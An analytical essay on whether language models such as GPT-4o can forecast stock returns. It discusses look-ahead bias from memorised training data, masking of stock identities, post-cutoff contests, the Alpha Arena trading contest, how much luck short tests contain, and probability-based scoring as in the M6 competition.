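People who entered the stock-ranking contests in 2016 and 2017 could not know the week's outcome in advance, but GPT-4o's training text runs to 2023 and may include it. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, the error of crediting a forecaster with skill when it already had information about the outcome. They have tried instructing the model to ignore information about the outcomes and hiding which stocks it is ranking. Testing only on returns from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, is a cleaner solution.

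### What GPT-4o remembers

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured GPT-4o's memory by giving it a name and a date and asking for the price. The table shows the average error in its answers. The pre-cutoff figures for single companies cover 2014 to 2023, except for Meta, which listed in 2012.

| What GPT-4o had to recall | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
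|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Meta, month-end price | 0.4% | 29.6% |
| Largest fifth of companies, month-end price | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Smallest fifth of companies, month-end price | 15.2% | 97.8% |
| S&P 500, monthly return | 3.4 points | 3.2 points |

The model clearly remembered price levels, especially those of the index and of famous companies, but the contest tables contained only returns. Its answers about the size of the index's monthly returns were no more accurate for months before the cutoff than for months after it, although it got the direction right in 85% of the earlier months.

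When the prompt included a stock's two previous month-end prices, GPT-4o got the direction of the next move right about 75% of the time before the cutoff. It did just as well after the cutoff, when it had nothing to recall, so the earlier result is weaker evidence of memory than it looks. No known method forecasts monthly moves that well, so the way the researchers scored direction probably inflated both figures.

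### Why instructions to forget fail

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter. They counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 2.5% as actual growth. When the restriction appeared only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), 97.6% of the answers were correct for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters. When the user's message repeated the restriction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69% of the rest right.

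They also asked GPT-4o for the S&P 500's close on each day, telling it to use no knowledge from after the previous day. The average error was 0.8%, compared with 0.6% without the restriction. GPT-4o still got the direction of the day's move right 70% of the time. This is better evidence that it used later knowledge than the small error is, because repeating the previous day's close would be about as accurate.

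A prompt can't remove knowledge from the model's parameters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from the answers alone whether such an instruction worked, because a correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may be a real mistake or the result of the model imitating someone who doesn't know the outcome. The same is true of a model fine-tuned to forget, unless researchers can examine what changed inside it.

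They also apply this argument to studies that find biases, since a model that appears to extrapolate might only be imitating a forecaster of the time. That could explain the results of the stock-ranking contests only if GPT-4o had first recognised the stocks or the dates.

### Whether a model can recognise anonymous returns

Removing names often fails to hide a company's identity in long texts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues stripped the names, dates, places and numbers from the opening statements of company earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies and in 31% of calls by small ones. When given a single masked headline about a company in the largest tenth, the model named the right one only 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing.

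*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with price data. Ten recent models received masked data on stocks in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, and had to identify the stock and the date. The highest accuracy of any model in naming the stock was 3.0% with one guess and 10.2% with five guesses, compared with 0.3% and 1.7% for random guessing. No model got both the stock (within five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) right in more than 1.5% of cases.

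Zhu and colleagues consider the remaining leakage negligible. Recognition was rare but several times more common than chance. Their models also had more clues than GPT-4o did in the contests, including daily prices, trading volumes and the section of the exchange where each stock traded.

Even if GPT-4o had recognised a contest stock from twelve weekly returns, it would still have needed to remember what the stock did the following week. An average error of 3.2% in a recalled price is not much smaller than an ordinary weekly move, so the difference between two recalled prices would usually be a poor estimate of one week's return. There may be exceptions, such as Meta.

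The rankings also suggest that the model wasn't relying on memory, because they followed the previous week's order closely and had almost no relation to the returns that followed. Chen and colleagues point out that remembering the outcomes would normally make a forecasting bias harder to find. Anonymous returns therefore seem to be a reasonable safeguard for this task, though the model's failure to recognise stocks in one test doesn't prove that it remembered nothing. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) instead tries to diagnose lookahead bias in a given set of forecasts, without removing it.

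### Simulated contests from 2024

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on returns from after its training. For each week, they built 22 new contests, two for each of 11 sectors, by drawing ten stocks at random from the same sector for each contest. One set ran from March to December 2023 and the other from March to November 2024. The second set started in March so that the twelve weeks of returns in each prompt would also come from after December 2023. Together the two sets contained 1,892 contests over 86 weeks.

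The coefficient on the latest week's return was 23.3 in the earlier set and 25.6 in the later one. GPT-4o favoured recent winners just as strongly when it could not have seen the returns, which is good evidence that memorisation did not cause the pattern.

Both coefficients are well below the 38.84 from the original contests, but the model may have copied last week's order just as closely, because the coefficient also falls when returns are more spread out. With the same copying, the coefficient would be about 25 if weekly returns had a standard deviation of 6.6% instead of 4.25%, and 6.6% is plausible for stocks drawn at random from whole sectors.

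Chen and colleagues put GPT-4o's training cutoff at December 2023, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues put it at October 2023, citing OpenAI's documentation for the version released in August 2024. The model's recall of prices also collapsed from October 2023 on. The later contests fall after both dates. But if October is right, about 13 weeks of the earlier set also came after the cutoff, which makes the comparison between the two sets slightly less clean.

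The habit persisted in the simulated contests, but Chen and colleagues do not report how the rankings compared with later returns, so the results don't show whether the rankings were accurate. A test of accuracy would also have been imprecise, because the later set covers only about 39 weeks. If luck varied as much from week to week as it did in the original contests, the margin of error would be about 1.6 times as large as in those contests.

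Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against using small samples of this kind to check accuracy. A small sample can easily show similar results before and after the cutoff even when memory made a large difference. They argue that data from after the cutoff should be the main test if there is enough of it to be informative.

### Ten newer models on masked Chinese stocks

Zhu and colleagues tested much newer models over a longer period. Ten models each managed a simulated portfolio of CSI 300 stocks from January 2024 to April 2026, starting with one million yuan. They received prices, trading volumes and measures calculated from them, but no news or company accounts. Each trading day, a model could look up data with six tools and then submit orders, which the simulator carried out at the next day's opening price. The models could not sell short. Trading costs were 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on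 sales.

Much of this period came before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the test depends on masking. The software replaced company names with labels such as "asset_0042" and dates with day numbers. The researchers ran each model several times, apparently three, and report the median result.

In the table, the largest fall is the biggest drop from a previous peak. The yearly information ratio is the average return above the index divided by how much that difference varied. The last two columns break down part of each portfolio's return.

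| Model | Total return | Largest fall | Information ratio | From style (points) | From stock selection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 85.3% | 24.5% | 0.48 | 29.2 | -0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 24.6% | 0.29 | 11.8 | -14.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 61.0% | 15.6% | 0.29 | 15.5 | -4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 26.7% | 0.26 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.4% | 0.25 | 26.4 | -7.4 |
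| CSI 300 index | 36.9% | | | | |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 21.9% | 29.0% | -0.13 | 17.5 | -13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 49.7% | -0.11 | 23.6 | -38.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.4% | 42.4% | -0.29 | 23.1 | -43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | -3.6% | 44.9% | -0.40 | 27.5 | -61.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | -24.2% | 45.5% | -0.77 | 22.0 | -77.8 |

To make the split, Zhu and colleagues fitted this equation to all the stocks on each day:

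stock's return = common return + sum of (exposure to each style × that style's return) + remainder

A style is a measurable characteristic of a stock, such as high volatility or a strong past year. If volatile stocks did well, a portfolio full of them shows a gain from style. A portfolio's return from stock selection is the sum of the parts of its stocks' returns that the equation does not explain, weighted by the size of each holding. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive return from stock selection, and it was practically zero.

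The researchers conclude that the profits came largely from movements in the market and in popular styles, with little sign of lasting skill at selecting stocks. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, reads the results the same way. His investment newsletter notes that five models beat the index and five did not, and calls some of the selection results catastrophic. (He describes the test as lasting 16 months, but it covered about 27.)

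That conclusion is too strong as an answer to whether models can forecast from past prices. All nine styles in the equation are calculated from past prices and trading volumes. If a model correctly expected last year's winners to keep rising and bought them, its gain would count as style, not stock selection. The split shows that the models added nothing to simple measures of past trading, but not whether they chose their styles by skill or luck. All ten models, including the worst, gained from style in this period.

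Trading costs may explain part of the worst results. The four models with the lowest selection figures bought and sold stock worth 73 to 101 times their portfolio each year. At the stated rates, this trading would have cost about 7% to 10% of the portfolio a year.

Results probably also varied a lot between runs of the same model. GPT-5.5's median run gained 61.3%, but the daily returns in the split, averaged over its runs, add up to only 36.9%. The split adds returns without compounding them, which by a rough calculation explains only about a quarter of the gap.

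Fourteen of eighteen conventional forecasting models, trained on nine price-based measures from earlier years, beat the index. The best gained 86.6%, about as much as Qwen, but never fell more than 7.4% from its peak. The trained models tended to pick calm stocks, while the language models tended to pick volatile ones that had recently been rising. The language models' strongest tilt was towards stocks with high intraday momentum. Their holdings averaged 1.06 standard deviations above the typical stock on this measure, while the trained models' holdings were slightly below the typical stock. In one masked example, Step 3.5 Flash justified a purchase by noting that the stock had the highest return over the past 20 days. Language models from 2026 thus still seem to pick stocks that have recently risen, even when they have tools for looking up other information.

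Masking also changed how models explained their trades. Given only numbers and a real stock code, Step 3.5 Flash called Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader", which it could only have known from training. Without market data, it still traded when it saw the real stock codes but held cash when they were masked. Three other models, tested over ten short periods, had median returns 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points higher with real names and dates than with masked ones. Memory could explain these differences, but they are small and no significance test was reported.

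### Alpha Arena

The AI company Nof1 avoided look-ahead bias by having models trade live with real money. In the first season of its contest, Alpha Arena, six models each traded with $10,000 from October 18 to November 3, 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models received only numerical data, such as prices, trading volumes and technical indicators, and no news. They traded contracts on six cryptocurrencies, not stocks, and could bet on rises or falls with borrowed money. Nof1 asked each model for a decision every two to three minutes.

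Two of the six models made money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok 4 and $4,126 for GPT-5. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives the same figures for the two winners, but its figures for the other four differ by up to about $1,300.

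A single trade could change the standings. On October 19, Claude had about $10,300 in its account and bought $67,000 worth of Bitcoin, citing strong momentum. Bitcoin rose 2.8% in less than 16 hours, and the trade earned about $1,800, or 18% of the account; an equal fall would have lost about as much. DeepSeek was more than $13,000 ahead at one point, according to ForkLog, but finished with a profit of $489.

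Fees also mattered. Benzinga reports that Gemini made 238 trades and Claude 38, and quotes Nof1 as saying that trading costs dominated the results of early runs. A model could therefore lose money even if its forecasts were no worse than chance. Nof1 expected none of the models to do well, warned that early success might be luck, and found that seemingly trivial changes to the prompt had large effects on how models traded.

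Caixin Global's *Trading by Algorithm* (2025) reports that a contest with real US stocks followed in the last weeks of 2025, with several models again starting with $10,000 each. If a trading contest also supplies news, a profit is weak evidence that a model can forecast from prices. News also makes masking harder, as the earnings calls showed, so tests that include it depend much more on live trading or on data from after the cutoff.

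### How much luck a short contest contains

If all six Alpha Arena models had been guessing, each with an independent 50% chance of making money before fees, there would have been an 89% chance that at least two did so. Qwen's gain of 22% would not have been surprising either. An account that typically moves by 5% a day, which takes only modest borrowing in cryptocurrencies, will typically move by 5% × √16 = 20% over 16 days. The luckiest of six such accounts would gain about 25% on average.

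Real skill would have been almost invisible. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, about twice that of the US stock market, has only a 58% chance of making money over 16 days, compared with 50% for a guesser. In general, the expected t-statistic of a trading record is about

true yearly ratio × √(length of the record in years)

so even this trader would need four years to reach an expected value of 2, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

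The same formula shows that the ranking of the models in the Chinese test is weak evidence of skill. The test covered 548 trading days, or 2.2 years, so Qwen's information ratio of 0.48 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 0.7. The luckiest of ten models with no skill would reach about 1.5 on average if their results were independent. Kimi's t-statistic is -1.1, so even its heavy loss relative to the index could be bad luck. Running each model more times would not help, because every run uses the same market returns. A model with Qwen's ratio would need about 17 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2.

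Li et al. (2025) built FINSABER, a testing system that covers 20 years of data and a wider selection of stocks than earlier tests of language models. But today's models were trained on text about most of those years, so a long test brings back the risk of look-ahead bias. Researchers can avoid this by training a series of models, each only on text from before a certain date, and testing each on the period that follows. However, these are not the commercial chat models that investors use.

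### A better way to score forecasts

Each round of a contest can provide more information if the organisers score probabilities instead of profits. The M6 competition scored human teams on both in twelve live four-week rounds between March 2022 and early 2023 (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). The teams forecast 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on. They also chose a portfolio, which the organisers scored separately.

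The forecasts received a ranked probability score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and higher for worse ones. The calculation takes running totals of the probabilities from the lowest fifth upwards, does the same for the actual outcome, and averages the squared differences between the two. If an asset finishes in the top fifth and a team gave every fifth a probability of 20%, the team's running totals are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the outcome's are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The score is (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.24. Over all 100 assets, this uninformed forecast always averages 0.16.

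Unlike the stock-ranking contests, this system lets a forecaster admit ignorance by giving every fifth a 20% chance. Someone who instead puts 100% on a randomly chosen fifth for each asset will average 0.32, which is twice as high and therefore worse. A model that treated last week's order as certain to repeat would do about as badly if that order had no relation to the outcome.

Only 38 of the 163 teams that entered from the start scored better than the uninformed forecast over the whole competition. Of the same 163, 47 built a better portfolio than one with equal amounts in every asset, and only 11 did both. Some of the poor results reflect lack of effort, since 39 teams submitted forecasts once and never updated them.

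Three teams beat the uninformed forecast in all twelve rounds. If each round had been an independent coin flip, we would expect 0.04 of the 163 teams to do this, so these three very probably had some skill. But they may have been good at predicting which assets would be volatile rather than which would rise. As in the stock-ranking contests, volatile assets were more likely to finish at either end of the ranking, and a team could improve its score by using that fact alone.

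Makridakis and colleagues caution that one year is too short to separate skill from luck in the investment results. M6 also let teams use any information, including news. To test whether chat models can forecast from past prices under M6's rules, organisers would need to run a separate track, give the models only returns, and score their forecasts against both the uninformed forecast and one based on each asset's volatility.
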